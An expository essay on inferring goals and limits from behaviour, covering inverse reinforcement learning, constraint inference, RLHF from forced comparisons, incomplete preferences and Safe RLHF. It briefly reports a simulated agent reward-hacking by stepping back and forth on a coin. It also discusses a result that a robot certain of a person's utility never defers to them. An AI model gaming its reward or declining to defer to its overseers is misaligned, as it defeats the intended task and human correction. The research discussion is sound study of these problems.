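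Households with separate budgets still trade food against other goods. A household that receives $200 in benefits and spends $100 more on groceries has freed the other $100 for other uses, though at $450 of groceries its marginal exchange rate between the two is 70 cents instead of $1.

An observer cannot tell from purchases alone whether a household has made a mistake. If the household cares about keeping food money for food, spending $450 on groceries may be its best choice. If the separate budget is only a shortcut, on reflection it would prefer to spend $370. An experimenter could explain to recipients that the grocery card frees their own cash and show them what they could buy with it. Households that had overlooked this should then spend less on groceries, while those that value the separate budget for its own sake should not change their spending.

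## Inferring goals and limits from observed behaviour

Drivers choosing a route weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery. Few could say how much weight they give each, but researchers can try to infer the weights from their trips. They can do this with inverse reinforcement learning, which uses an agent's behaviour to work out the reward function it appears to maximise. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a route preference function with 360 million parameters. Recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. As far as Rawat and Rust know, this is the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning.

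Programmers infer drivers' goals because a program that only copied drivers' habits would have nothing to copy on a new road. Economists estimate preferences for a similar reason. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past records can't directly show what a cut would do. Economists therefore inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and simulated lower ones. Both programmers and economists assume that the function they infer stays the same when circumstances change. That assumption can fail if people also obey limits that the function leaves out.

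### States, actions, policy and reward

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a Markov decision process, a model of someone making a series of choices. The model includes states (the situations the person may be in), the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function r(s, a) gives a number for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor makes later rewards count less. A policy specifies what the person does in every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses rewards to search for a good policy, while inverse reinforcement learning searches for the reward function from samples of a policy.

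For someone dividing the week between paid work and family, the state consists of the wage, any gift and the number of usable hours, and the action is the number of hours worked. A learning program, or learner, could work as follows.

1. It records the state and the person's action each week.
2. It starts with a candidate reward, such as income plus $10 for every family hour.
3. It computes the best policy for that reward.
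4. It compares this policy with the record, adjusts the reward to bring them closer, and returns to step 3.
5. Once they match, it uses the reward to predict what the person will do in new states, or to choose on their behalf.

Step 3 is easy here because one week's choice doesn't affect the next. It is harder for drivers. A driver who joins a motorway can't leave before the next exit, so the learner has to plan a whole trip for every candidate reward.

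People also make choices that would not rank first under any sensible reward. Many learners allow for this with the maximum entropy model, which Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008. In its simplest form, each possible course of action has probability exp(R)/Z, where R is its total reward and Z is the sum of exp(R) over everything the person could have done. A course of action whose total reward is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

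### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the inverse problem into this framework in 2000. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) explains that one of its main difficulties is that infinitely many rewards may fit the same policy. The most trivial is zero reward for everything, which makes every policy optimal.

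Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling all the rewards changes no choice. Some of it disappears when the learner sees the person in enough different environments, as it does for Persons A and B once they receive a gift. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identify ambiguity that more observation can't remove. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

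Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. For any reward, some planner (a rule that turns rewards into behaviour) would produce the observed behaviour, because a planner may ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. Person B, for example, appears to want as much income as possible without going below 50 family hours. But B could instead want as little income as possible and always pick the permitted option that serves this aim worst. Both descriptions predict the same choices in every situation.

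The second description seems absurd, but it can't be rejected for being too complicated. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Reversing the sign of both takes only a few extra characters, so the money-hating B is about as simple as the money-loving one. Other absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit the behaviour. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always produces the observed behaviour. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and these pairs contain hardly anything more. A realistic account of someone's goals and biases would need a longer program.

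The argument depends on the programming language, because in a contrived language the sensible pair could have the shortest program. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. This seems fair, since otherwise the choice of language could determine the answer.

Which of the fitting pairs is correct doesn't matter for predicting behaviour, because they all predict the same thing. It matters when a program acts for someone, since a program that inferred that B hates money would turn down B's pay rises. In the worst case, if a program acted on one of the compatible rewards, the person would lose at least half as much as under the worst possible policy. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that learners need assumptions about people's goals or rationality that observation can't supply. They add that people must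 already share such assumptions, because they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. The learners below all assume that the person they observe, called the demonstrator, chooses well or nearly well.

### Three learners and Person B

Suppose three learners see B only in ordinary weeks, when B has 100 usable hours and no income except wages. B works 50 hours in each of these weeks.

The first learner fits a linear reward equal to income plus v dollars for every family hour. At a wage of $20, only v = 20 is consistent with working 50 hours. Every number of working hours then gives the same reward at that wage, as it did for the planner who put a fixed value of $20 on every family hour. At a wage of $40, the learner predicts 100 hours of work.

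Showing the learner both wages doesn't help. Suppose it uses the maximum entropy model, considers every whole number of hours from 0 to 100, and fits one weight on income and another on family time. The best fit is a weight of zero on both, because choosing hours at random gives the observed average of 50 hours at each wage. The learner would therefore conclude that the person is indifferent to both income and family time, when they are actually following a strict rule.

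The second learner fits a logarithmic reward, ln(income) + a × ln(family hours). When a = 1, this is Person A's function, so it fits B's hours at every wage but makes the wrong prediction for the $400 gift.

The third learner assumes that B wants income and infers which weeks B has ruled out. In every ordinary week B could have earned more by cutting family time below 50 hours but didn't, so the learner infers a floor of 50. Its predictions are right for both the raise and the gift.

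| | Linear reward, fitted at $20 | Logarithmic reward | Income with a floor | B works | A works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 wage | 50, as a tie | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| $40 wage | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| $20 wage, $400 gift | any number | 40 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| $20 wage, 80 usable hours | any number | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40 |

The third learner succeeds because its designer specified that B cares about income and that the limit concerns family time. If the designer had specified a limit on working hours instead, the learner would have inferred a cap of 50, like the one in Person C's contract, and been wrong about the 80-hour week.

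A learner that treats limits as absolute also fails on Person A, whose ordinary weeks look just like B's. It infers a floor on family hours that A doesn't have, so it predicts 50 hours of work after the gift and 30 in the short week, but A works 40 in both. Adding these weeks to the learner's data doesn't fix the problem. A has only 40 family hours in the short week, and an absolute limit can't rule out something A has done, so the learner must lower the floor to 40. It then predicts 60 hours of work in ordinary weeks, when A works 50.

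### When a penalty can replace a limit

Researchers model people like B with a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function and a budget to an ordinary Markov decision process. The best policy has the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays within the budget. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes soft limits, where the budget is above zero and a person may sometimes incur the cost, from hard limits, where the budget is zero and they never do.

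In any one environment with finitely many states and actions, a penalty can stand in for the limit. If J(π) is the expected reward of policy π and C(π) its expected cost, there is a weight λ at which the best constrained policy also maximises

J(π) − λ × C(π)

The reason is that choosing at random between two policies averages their rewards and their costs, so the achievable combinations of reward and cost form a convex set, one without dents. The slope of the set's upper edge where the cost reaches the budget is λ, the shadow price of the limit. For B's floor, λ equals the wage, as the earlier Lagrange multiplier calculation showed.

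But the slope depends on the environment. Suppose B relaxes the rule, so that family time only has to average 50 hours a week over the year, and that half the weeks pay $20 an hour and half pay $40. B earns most by working 100 hours in every $40 week and none in the others. A learner can reproduce this without assuming any limit by valuing a family hour at any sum between $20 and $40, such as $30. The next year, half the weeks pay $40 an hour and half pay $60. B now works only in the $60 weeks, but the learner, still valuing a family hour at $30, predicts 100 hours of work and no family time every week.

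A learner can be less exact about hard limits, because a penalty that is larger than necessary does no harm. But as with the earlier penalty for B's missing family hours, the learner can't infer from records at one wage how large the penalty must be, unless its designer tells it to treat the floor as absolute.

Limits can also hide part of the reward. Someone with B's floor might want income but also value each family hour at $10. At any wage above $10, this person works 50 hours, as B does. At $5 an hour they stop working, while B still works 50. A learner given data only from weeks with wages above $10 couldn't distinguish the two, even if it were also given the floor.

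Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse when a learned reward carries over to new environments and new limits. They show that this is guaranteed only if the learner has identified the true reward up to a constant. This condition is hard to meet, since many rewards that differ by more than a constant may fit one person's recorded behaviour. They accept that a reward that penalises unsafe behaviour can capture safety implicitly, but consider it essential to treat safety explicitly if the reward is to transfer efficiently.

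### Searching for the limit

Constraint inference uses an agent's behaviour to work out which limits it appears to respect. Different combinations of rewards and limits can explain the same behaviour, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. Most methods therefore take the reward as known and look for the smallest set of limits that explains the behaviour the reward does not account for.

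Scobee and Sastry infer limits with the maximum entropy model. Forbidding an option makes the remaining ones more likely, so the best limit to add is the one that removes the most probability without forbidding anything the demonstrator did. Suppose B could work 40, 50, 60 or 70 hours a week and, without limits, the extra pay makes each option ten times as likely as the one before. The model then gives B's 50-hour week a probability of only 0.9%.

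1. The learner forbids the 70-hour week, which had about 90% of the probability. The 50-hour week now has a probability of 9%.
2. It forbids the 60-hour week, and the probability rises to 91%.
3. Forbidding the 40-hour week would raise it to 100%, but the learner stops, because the improvement is too small.

Without a stopping rule, the learner would always end up forbidding everything it hadn't seen. Scobee and Sastry's rule is based on how much closer the model's predictions come to the observed behaviour. For someone who always makes the same choice, this improvement is the rise in the natural logarithm of that choice's probability. Step 3 would add 0.095, just below the 0.1 threshold they used in their main tests.

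They first tried the method on 100 simulated journeys across a grid of 81 cells. It recovered forbidden cells, a forbidden move and a forbidden type of terrain, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so hardly any journey would have included that move even if it had been allowed. Similarly, nobody could infer B's floor from weeks in which B was offered only 30 hours of work.

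The experimenters also recorded 16 volunteers walking across a floor. From walks through the empty space, the learner fitted a reward for short paths. The experimenters then added an obstacle, and from the new walks the learner correctly inferred that something was blocking the middle, though it marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered, along with three that were free. Detecting an external obstacle doesn't show that the method can find limits that people impose on themselves, which they may relax in an emergency. The method requires every demonstration to respect the limit, so one crisis week with 45 family hours would lower B's inferred floor to 45.

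### Learning a limit in two steps

Checking possible limits one by one is impractical when a robot can be in infinitely many positions. Anwar and colleagues instead trained a neural network to classify each combination of state and action as permitted or forbidden.

1. It finds the policy with the highest reward under the current limits.
2. It compares this policy with the demonstrator's behaviour and adjusts the limits to exclude what the policy does and the demonstrator avoids.

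The learner starts with no limits, so the best policy for B's income is to work 100 hours a week. B never works that much, so the learner begins to forbid long weeks, and the next policy has fewer hours. These two steps repeat until the policy's hours are close to B's. An extra term in the calculation favours forbidding as little as possible.

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, write the second step as choosing the cost function c that maximises

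C(learner's policy) − C(demonstrator's policy)

where C is the total cost under c. The learner looks for whatever most distinguishes its own behaviour from the demonstrator's, and then has to avoid it.

Anwar and colleagues first tested their learner on a simulated track with coins on some squares. The designer wants the agent to drive round the track, but the agent earns more by stepping back and forth on one coin. From demonstrations of proper laps, the learner inferred limits that ruled this out. In two further tests, simulated robots called HalfCheetah and Ant earned rewards for covering distance. Going backwards was easier, so the researchers forbade the area behind a certain line, and the learner had to infer this limit from the behaviour of robots that obeyed it.

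One rival method, a form of reward learning, kept the known reward and learned a correction to it that could make forbidden actions extremely unattractive. In the original environments, this method performed as well as the one that learned limits, and both matched the demonstrator. Ordinary reward learning can therefore achieve some of the same results, as one would expect if a large enough penalty can replace a hard limit.

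The methods gave different results when the researchers transferred what they had learned from Ant to two other robots, one meant to move in a circle and an Ant with two disabled legs. Only the robots with the separately learned limits matched a demonstrator's performance. Those with the learned correction never broke the rule, but they received less reward than robots trained without any limits. Anwar and colleagues suggest that the correction was too restrictive. This is evidence against one way of learning a correction, and another way might have produced a penalty that transferred better.

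### Limits that depend on the task

A learner that has seen somebody do only one task can easily infer too many limits. If a commuter always walks from the station to the office, they never visit most of the town, and any short cut they don't know about will look forbidden. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, therefore combine demonstrations of several tasks that have different rewards but share the same limit. If a street looks forbidden on the way to the office but the commuter uses it on the way to the gym, the learner can infer that it is permitted.

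Yang and Sibai used a variant of this method to build safety filters, programs that correct a controller's commands only when they would be dangerous. They wanted to learn limits that are hard to write down, such as how close counts as tailgating. In simulations of two ground vehicles, a pendulum and a quadrotor drone, their filters did better than two earlier methods and about as well as filters trained with the correct safety labels. They acknowledge that if an expert departs from the assumed controller for reasons other than safety, the learner will count some harmless states as forbidden. A learner would make the same error about Person A, who works less after a gift for reasons unrelated to a limit.

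Even an accurately learned limit may not be the demonstrator's own rule. Suppose a parent always leaves work by 5 pm because the journey home takes 90 minutes and the children go to bed at 6:30. A learner that sees only the departures will infer a rule against working after 5. If the family moves to within 15 minutes of the office, the parent can stay until 6:15, and the inferred rule is too strict. If they move two hours away, the rule is too lax, because leaving at 5 means missing bedtime.

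Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that constraint inference generally approximates the set of states from which failure has become unavoidable, which includes more than the failures themselves. Being at the office at 5:30 is such a state when the journey takes 90 minutes. The learned set makes planning easier, because a program that stays out of it can still avoid failing. But the set depends on how the environment works, including how long the journey takes, so it doesn't transfer well to an environment that works differently.

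One proposal is to collect demonstrations under many different conditions and forbid only the states that the learner would forbid under all of them. With journeys of 90 and 15 minutes, the common limit would be 6:15. As the journeys get shorter, this limit approaches the actual bedtime of 6:30.

### One limit, different preferences

Most of these methods also require the demonstrator's reward as an input, which nobody has for a group of real people. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) tried to infer shared limits and individual preferences together. Their example is urban driving, where cautious and aggressive drivers obey the same speed limits.

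The learner groups the demonstrations by likely preference, fits a reward for each group, and then forbids places that nobody visited if forbidding them makes everyone's behaviour more probable. It repeats these steps until the results stop changing. It was tested on simulated travellers in a small grid, all heading for the same goal. Half preferred to cross grass and half preferred rocks, and none could enter water. From 20 unlabelled journeys, the learner recovered both preferences and marked the water as forbidden. It also forbade some ordinary cells that nobody had happened to visit.

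On a grid of 25 cells, Shah and colleagues' method identified forbidden cells with a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. But its ability to represent different preferences doesn't seem to explain the improvement. When they repeated the experiment 50 times, the full method had an average error of 0.023 and a version that assumed everyone had the same preference had 0.027, a small difference compared with the variation between runs.

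The simulated travellers also disliked water, and the learner gave water a negative weight in both rewards as well as forbidding it. Either the weight or the prohibition could explain why nobody went there, so the test helps little with the harder problem of telling a strong dislike from a limit. Telling them apart would require some travellers to gain a great deal by crossing the water, because only those who merely disliked it would then cross.

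### Learning from people who never break the rule

In step 1 of the two-step method, the learner has to try policies under limits it hasn't yet learned properly, which outside a simulator could mean crashing a real robot. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) learn the limits from safe demonstrations alone in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*.

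Their first method applies when the form of the limit is known and only a number, such as the position of a wall, has to be learned. It estimates one limit for all the demonstrations but gives each demonstration its own multipliers. For Person B, this means a single floor of 50 hours, with a shadow price of $20 in the $20 week and $40 in the $40 week. The linear reward failed on B because it used one price for both weeks.

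From one demonstration each, this method placed the line behind HalfCheetah at −2.98 (the true position was −3) and recovered a drone's limit exactly. It was less accurate on a version of Ant, where it placed the line at −2.05 instead of −3. The Ant demonstration was further from optimal, and the method relies on demonstrators doing as well as possible within their limits.

When the form of the limit is unknown, the learner uses a learned model of the environment to simulate small changes to what the demonstrator did. If a change would have earned more reward, the learner treats it as evidence of a limit. This inference assumes that the demonstrator's behaviour was the best the limit allowed. A change that earns more must then break a rule or leave the demonstrator unable to continue safely, because otherwise the original behaviour would not have been the best allowed. For example, B could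 have earned $20 more by working a 51st hour, so B must have ruled that out.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with an existing one that also received data from policies that might break the rules. In four simulated mazes, they measured the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden areas, where 1 is a perfect match. Their method averaged 0.71, and the existing method averaged 0.43. On five simulated robot tasks, their method cut rule violations by 35% to 97%. In three of the five, the robots also earned less reward than those trained with the existing method.

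The argument about the 51st hour requires knowing what the demonstrator wants. Person A also could have earned $20 more, but declined because an hour with family was worth slightly more than that. A learner designed on the assumption that A wanted only income would treat every such choice as proof of a limit. The method would therefore tend to find limits in people's behaviour wherever the assumed goal omits something they want.

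A learner that can choose what to observe is more likely to detect its mistake. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) let the learner pick the start and end points of the next demonstration. It keeps several guesses about the limit that fit the data so far, finds a place where it is very uncertain, and requests a journey likely to run along the boundary there. In simulations and on a physical robot arm with seven joints, this method located obstacles more accurately than choosing the points at random. A learner observing B could request an 80-hour week, which would show whether B has a floor on family time or a cap on work.

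### People and simulated demonstrators

The Google Maps study used real travellers' trips, but it fitted a reward and didn't look for self-imposed limits. Of the constraint-inference experiments described here, only Scobee and Sastry's used human demonstrators, 16 walkers whose limit was a physical obstacle. Anwar, Shah, Zhang and their colleagues used computer programs as demonstrators, as did Yang and Sibai. Qiu and colleagues also used programs, even when a physical arm carried out the movements.

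Most of these simulated demonstrators are programs that researchers built to maximise a reward within hard limits. The experiments therefore test whether a learner can recover limits known to exist, and give no evidence about whether people choose this way. The programs also don't make exceptions for a sick child or forget a limit on a busy day, as a person might. To test people, researchers could ask workers to write down any limits they keep on their hours, infer limits from the workers' records alone, and compare the two. They could then check whether the inferred limits or a fitted reward better predicts what the same workers do after a windfall or in a shortened week.

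## Learning from forced comparisons when people have no ranking

People can judge which of two answers is better much faster than they can write a good one, so developers of language models rely heavily on comparisons. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks one, and a program infers what people value from many such picks. The rater usually has to pick even when they can't rank the two.

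### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the comparisons as follows.

1. The language model writes two answers, A and B, and a rater picks one.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score r. It assumes that raters choose A over B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).
3. The developer trains the language model to write answers with high scores.

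The expression in step 2 is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B). It gives 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by 1 and 95% when A leads by 3. This is the maximum entropy model from inverse reinforcement learning, applied to a choice between two options. It allows for mistakes by raters but assumes they all share one complete ranking. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, fits the same formula to the same kind of data without a separate reward model.

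### Three comparisons that no single reward can fit

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a serious diagnosis. Answer A is candid about the chances of survival, while answer B is kinder but vaguer. Answer A+ is A with one clumsy sentence improved. Raters split 50:50 between A and B, and between A+ and B, but 95% prefer A+ to A. The choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist produced the same pattern.

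To match both even splits, all three answers need the same score, but then the model predicts an even split between A+ and A as well. To match the 95%, A+ needs a lead of about 2.94 over A. The best-fitting scores are a compromise. If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit predicts the right total number of wins for every answer. B wins half of its comparisons, so A and A+ must lie equally far below and above it, at −p and p. A+ wins 50% of one set and 95% of another, which gives

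1 / (1 + exp(−p)) + 1 / (1 + exp(−2p)) = 0.50 + 0.95

and p is about 0.66. The table shows what this model predicts, along with the predictions when the developer collects a different mix of comparisons.

| | Raters' choices | Equal numbers of each comparison | Ten times as many of A+ with A | A tenth as many of A+ with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 34% | 22% | 46% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% | 78% | 54% |
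| A+ over A | 95% | 79% | 92% | 57% |

In every case the model represents raters as preferring A+ to B, which they don't, and underestimates how much better A+ is than A. The size of the false preference depends on which questions the developer asked, even though the raters' views are the same throughout. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not fix this.

Developers often test a reward model by counting how often it picks the same answer as a rater in new comparisons, but this check would also miss the problem. With equal numbers of each comparison, this model would be right 65% of the time, and no model could do better, because nothing predicts a coin toss more than half the time. To find the problem, the developer would have to compare the predicted percentages with the actual ones.

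Step 3 can turn a modest invented preference into a large difference in behaviour. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour, with a weight β on the penalty. Ideal training would then multiply each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. If A+ and B were equally likely at first and β is 0.1, A+ becomes about 750 times as likely as B. Users would hardly ever see B, the kinder answer, even though the raters were evenly split.

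The misfit is evidence against the logistic formula, but it doesn't prove that the raters lack a complete ranking. They may judge similar answers more reliably than dissimilar ones. Suppose A and B are equally good, and A+ is better than both by 0.1. If the model divides this difference by 0.034 when comparing A+ with A, and by 5 when comparing A+ with B, it predicts that raters will choose A+ 95% and 50.5% of the time, respectively, so a single reward fits their choices almost perfectly.

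### Raters who disagree with each other

Pooled answers can show the same pattern even if every rater has a firm ranking. Half the raters may always prefer candour and the other half kindness, while nearly all like the rewritten sentence. Each rater then has a utility function, but the group has no single one. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may focus on holistic care and physicians on accurate diagnosis. A system trained on their pooled preferences could miss this difference.

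To separate the two explanations, a developer could ask each rater to choose between A and B four times, spacing the repeats among other questions and varying the order of the answers. Raters with firm views would give the same answer every time, while raters who pick at random would do so only one time in eight. If individual raters' answers also split evenly between A+ and B, indifference is an unlikely explanation, because an indifferent rater would choose A+.

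Repeating a comparison is better for detecting that a rater has no ranking than for confirming that they have a firm one, because a rater who can't rank the answers might remember their first choice and repeat it to appear consistent.

### Rational choices that look like mistakes

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show how forced answers can make a rational person look error-prone. They consider a person with two utility functions who prefers one option to another only if both functions favour it. When forced to choose between options that the functions rank in opposite orders, the person combines the two scores, with a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. If the weight on the first function has mean t and standard deviation τ, the probability of choosing x over y is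 approximately

Φ( (t × d₁ + (1 − t) × d₂) / (τ × |d₁ − d₂|) )

where d₁ and d₂ are the amounts by which x beats y under each function, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The top of the fraction is x's average lead, and the bottom is how much that lead varies.

Suppose the two functions measure candour and kindness, and a rater gives A scores of 6 and 2, B scores of 2 and 6, and A+ scores of 6.1 and 2. Let t be ½ and τ be 0.1. The rater chooses A over B 50% of the time, A+ over B 52% of the time and A+ over A almost always. The rater almost never picks an answer that scores worse on one function and no better on the other, but will give contradictory answers if asked to compare A and B repeatedly. An observer who assumes a single utility function will treat those contradictions as errors.

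The mistake matters for a machine that has to decide when to consult its user. Benavoli and colleagues study an assistance game in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences. It can carry out its plan, do nothing or let the person decide. If the robot is certain of the person's utility function and believes that the person makes mistakes, asking can only make the expected result worse. In the example, the robot would rate A+ 0.05 higher than B and expect the rater to choose B 48% of the time, for an average loss of about 0.024. But the rater loses nothing by choosing B, because they don't rank the two.

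Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot with this kind of certainty would never find it best to defer to such a person. They also prove that if the robot models both utility functions and the person may leave options unranked, deferring to a rational person is never dominated, meaning that no other action is clearly better. In their view, this essentially restores the result for a rational person with one utility function. The new result seems somewhat weaker, though, because acting without asking may also be undominated.

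Much of the problem comes from the robot's certainty. In 1,000 simulations with a single utility function and 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that used only its best estimate of that function never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty, by any of three methods, deferred in some simulations. So a developer could recover some deference without letting people leave options unranked.

### Equal or unranked

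A reward model can score two answers as equally good, but it can't leave them unranked. In a 2026 version of *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang argues that this limitation applies to optimisers in general. A self-driving car's planning program, for instance, typically adds weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and picks the route with the best total.

Some programs instead keep every option that can't be improved on one objective without losing on another. The set of these options, called the Pareto frontier, doesn't identify unranked options either. If the objectives are preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, an option that achieves only the first and one that achieves only the second are both on the frontier, though nobody would find it hard to choose between them. A shopper may also be exactly indifferent between two baskets of fruit on the frontier.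 Nearly equal probabilities don't identify unranked options either, because a program may assign them when it is uncertain or when the options are equally good.

People's reports can be ambiguous too. Benavoli and colleagues point out that someone with a single utility function may be unable to tell apart two options with similar utilities. Suppose a rater notices only utility differences larger than 1, and A, B and A+ have utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1.2. The rater prefers A+ to A but can't tell either from B, which again produces the small-improvement pattern.

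A second improvement can distinguish this rater from one with incomplete preferences. If A++ is noticeably better than A+, its utility is above 2.2, and the rater will prefer it to B. Two noticeable improvements in a row are always enough to create a preference in someone whose only difficulty is telling close options apart, but someone with incomplete preferences might need many more.

### Preferences as a stand-in for values

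Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to treating human values as preferences to satisfy. A comparison shows which answer someone chose but not why, so it is a poor guide to what they would want in a new situation. Scalar rewards also work only if people can always trade their values off against each other. One of their examples of someone who may not be able to is a person who must either stay in a democracy, where they are at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom.

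They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty and helpfulness, then weighs the results against each other where possible, and finally acts on a ranking that may have gaps. In the second stage, the person might, for example, follow a strict order of priority, or set limits on some values and maximise others. The framework therefore allows for both self-imposed limits and incomplete preferences. But they acknowledge that choices alone may reveal too little about the standards people use, and suggest drawing on what language models have learned about such concepts from text.

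Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that learning a reward suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values, but that a general assistant should follow standards for its role that the people affected have negotiated. Wang replies that the standards for a role can also conflict. A standard for medical chatbots that requires both candour and kindness would not settle the choice between A and B.

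The preference-based approach is common in research on aligning AI with human values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on the subject and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. Only 29 of the papers gave the number of people who had rated answers.

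These percentages probably overstate how far the whole field depends on preferences. Smart and colleagues sampled papers published up to 2024 that cited four influential works, all closely tied to learning from human comparisons, and papers that cite such works are likely to use the same technique. The two readers of each paper also disagreed fairly often on some questions. They agreed 84% of the time on whether it used utility maximisation, 75% on whether it defined values, and only 54% on whether it assumed one kind of value or several.

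### The case for one number

A chatbot has to give some answer even if people can't rank the candidates. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that keeping several objectives only postpones the problem, because when the system acts it must apply hidden weights, pick arbitrarily or ask a person. Spizzirri is criticising all fixed specifications of human values, including scalar rewards, but a defender of scalar rewards can use the same point. If some weighting is unavoidable, it may be better to write it down as a number that others can inspect.

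A single numerical score is also practical, because a training program can calculate whether any change to the language model raises it, and a developer can test it on new comparisons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that rewards are useful because they are compact, whereas a long list of people's comparisons would be little help with a new choice.

Fixed scores also keep a chatbot from making a series of swaps that leaves it with something worse, which could happen to the job-seeker with three offers. Without fixed scores, a chatbot that revises its drafts and picks at random when it can't rank two of them might replace A+ with B and then B with A.

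These are good reasons to use a number when choosing an answer, but they don't show that the number describes people's preferences. Spizzirri thinks a system that picks arbitrarily can no longer be called aligned with human values. That seems too strong, because if a rater doesn't rank A+ and B, picking either one doesn't go against the rater's preferences. It would be a more serious error to conclude from the system's choice that raters prefer candour.

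### Letting raters decline to rank

The simplest remedy is to add an "I cannot rank these" button. Its effect depends on how the developer uses the answers. If the program counts each one as half a vote for each option, the data match those from forced choices that split 50:50, and the fitted reward is the same.

If the program discards those answers, only the comparison of A+ with A remains, and the reward model can learn the full lead of 2.94 instead of understating it. But the model still gives B a score, based on other answers, and that score ranks B against A and A+. To leave B unranked against them, the developer needs a model that can represent a missing ranking.

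Wang doubts that the button would work on a large scale, because raters would have to distinguish a missing ranking from a tie and from uncertainty. Wang thinks this takes conceptual training, and that a small group of trained experts would not represent the public. Ties may be less of a problem, since Nielsen and Rigotti's participants rarely confused them with missing rankings in the laboratory. But participants also answered "I don't know" when payoffs were hidden, so a developer would still need to separate raters who can't rank two answers from those who lack information. The developer could follow up by asking raters whether more facts would help.

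### Several rewards kept apart

A system can represent missing rankings with several reward functions, just as a set of utility functions represents Person D's preferences. For example, a chatbot could use two functions for the diagnosis question, one that puts 60% of the weight on candour and one that puts 60% on kindness.

| | Candour | Kindness | Score with 60% on candour | Score with 60% on kindness |
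|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4.40 | 3.60 |
| A+ | 6.1 | 2 | 4.46 | 3.64 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 3.60 | 4.40 |

Both functions rank A+ above A, but they differ on how A+ compares with B. The chatbot therefore ranks A+ above A and leaves A+ and B unranked. Both functions would rank the candid answer above B only if it scored above 8 for candour.

Wang proposed but did not test a system of this kind, in which many reward models with slightly different weights must all agree. Benavoli and colleagues tried to learn two utility functions from the choices of a simulated person, who kept every option that was best under at least one function. When one option scored 9.47 on the first function and 3.05 on the second, and the other scored 7.25 and 1.79, the person kept only the first option. When the second option scored 9.10 and 8.88 instead, the person kept both. From 100 such choices, the learning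 algorithm recovered the two functions, apart from changes of scale that don't affect any choice.

The result shows that such learning is possible when the person can return both options and follows the assumed rule. Human raters may not follow it. Separately trained reward models could also disagree because they were trained on too little data, and a unanimity rule would treat that disagreement as a missing ranking. More comparisons should reduce this disagreement, but not disagreement that comes from the range of weights people find acceptable.

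A developer must also decide what happens when the models disagree. The system can ask the user, but Wang notes that a self-driving car can't hand over control at every hard choice. It can pick at random, which is fast but may be inappropriate when a lot is at stake. Or it can revise its own objectives until it has a preference, as people sometimes do through deliberation. Wang thinks no existing technology does this the way people do, and that it could lead a system towards goals its designers didn't intend.

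### A cap on harm

Developers can also use separate scores to impose a limit. In Safe RLHF, a training method from 2023, raters compare answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. One model learns a reward from the first set of comparisons, and another learns a harm score from the second. Training then maximises the average reward while keeping average harm at or below a cap. The program subtracts λ times the harm score from the reward, where λ is the shadow price of the cap. It raises λ while average harm is above the cap and lowers it while average harm is below.

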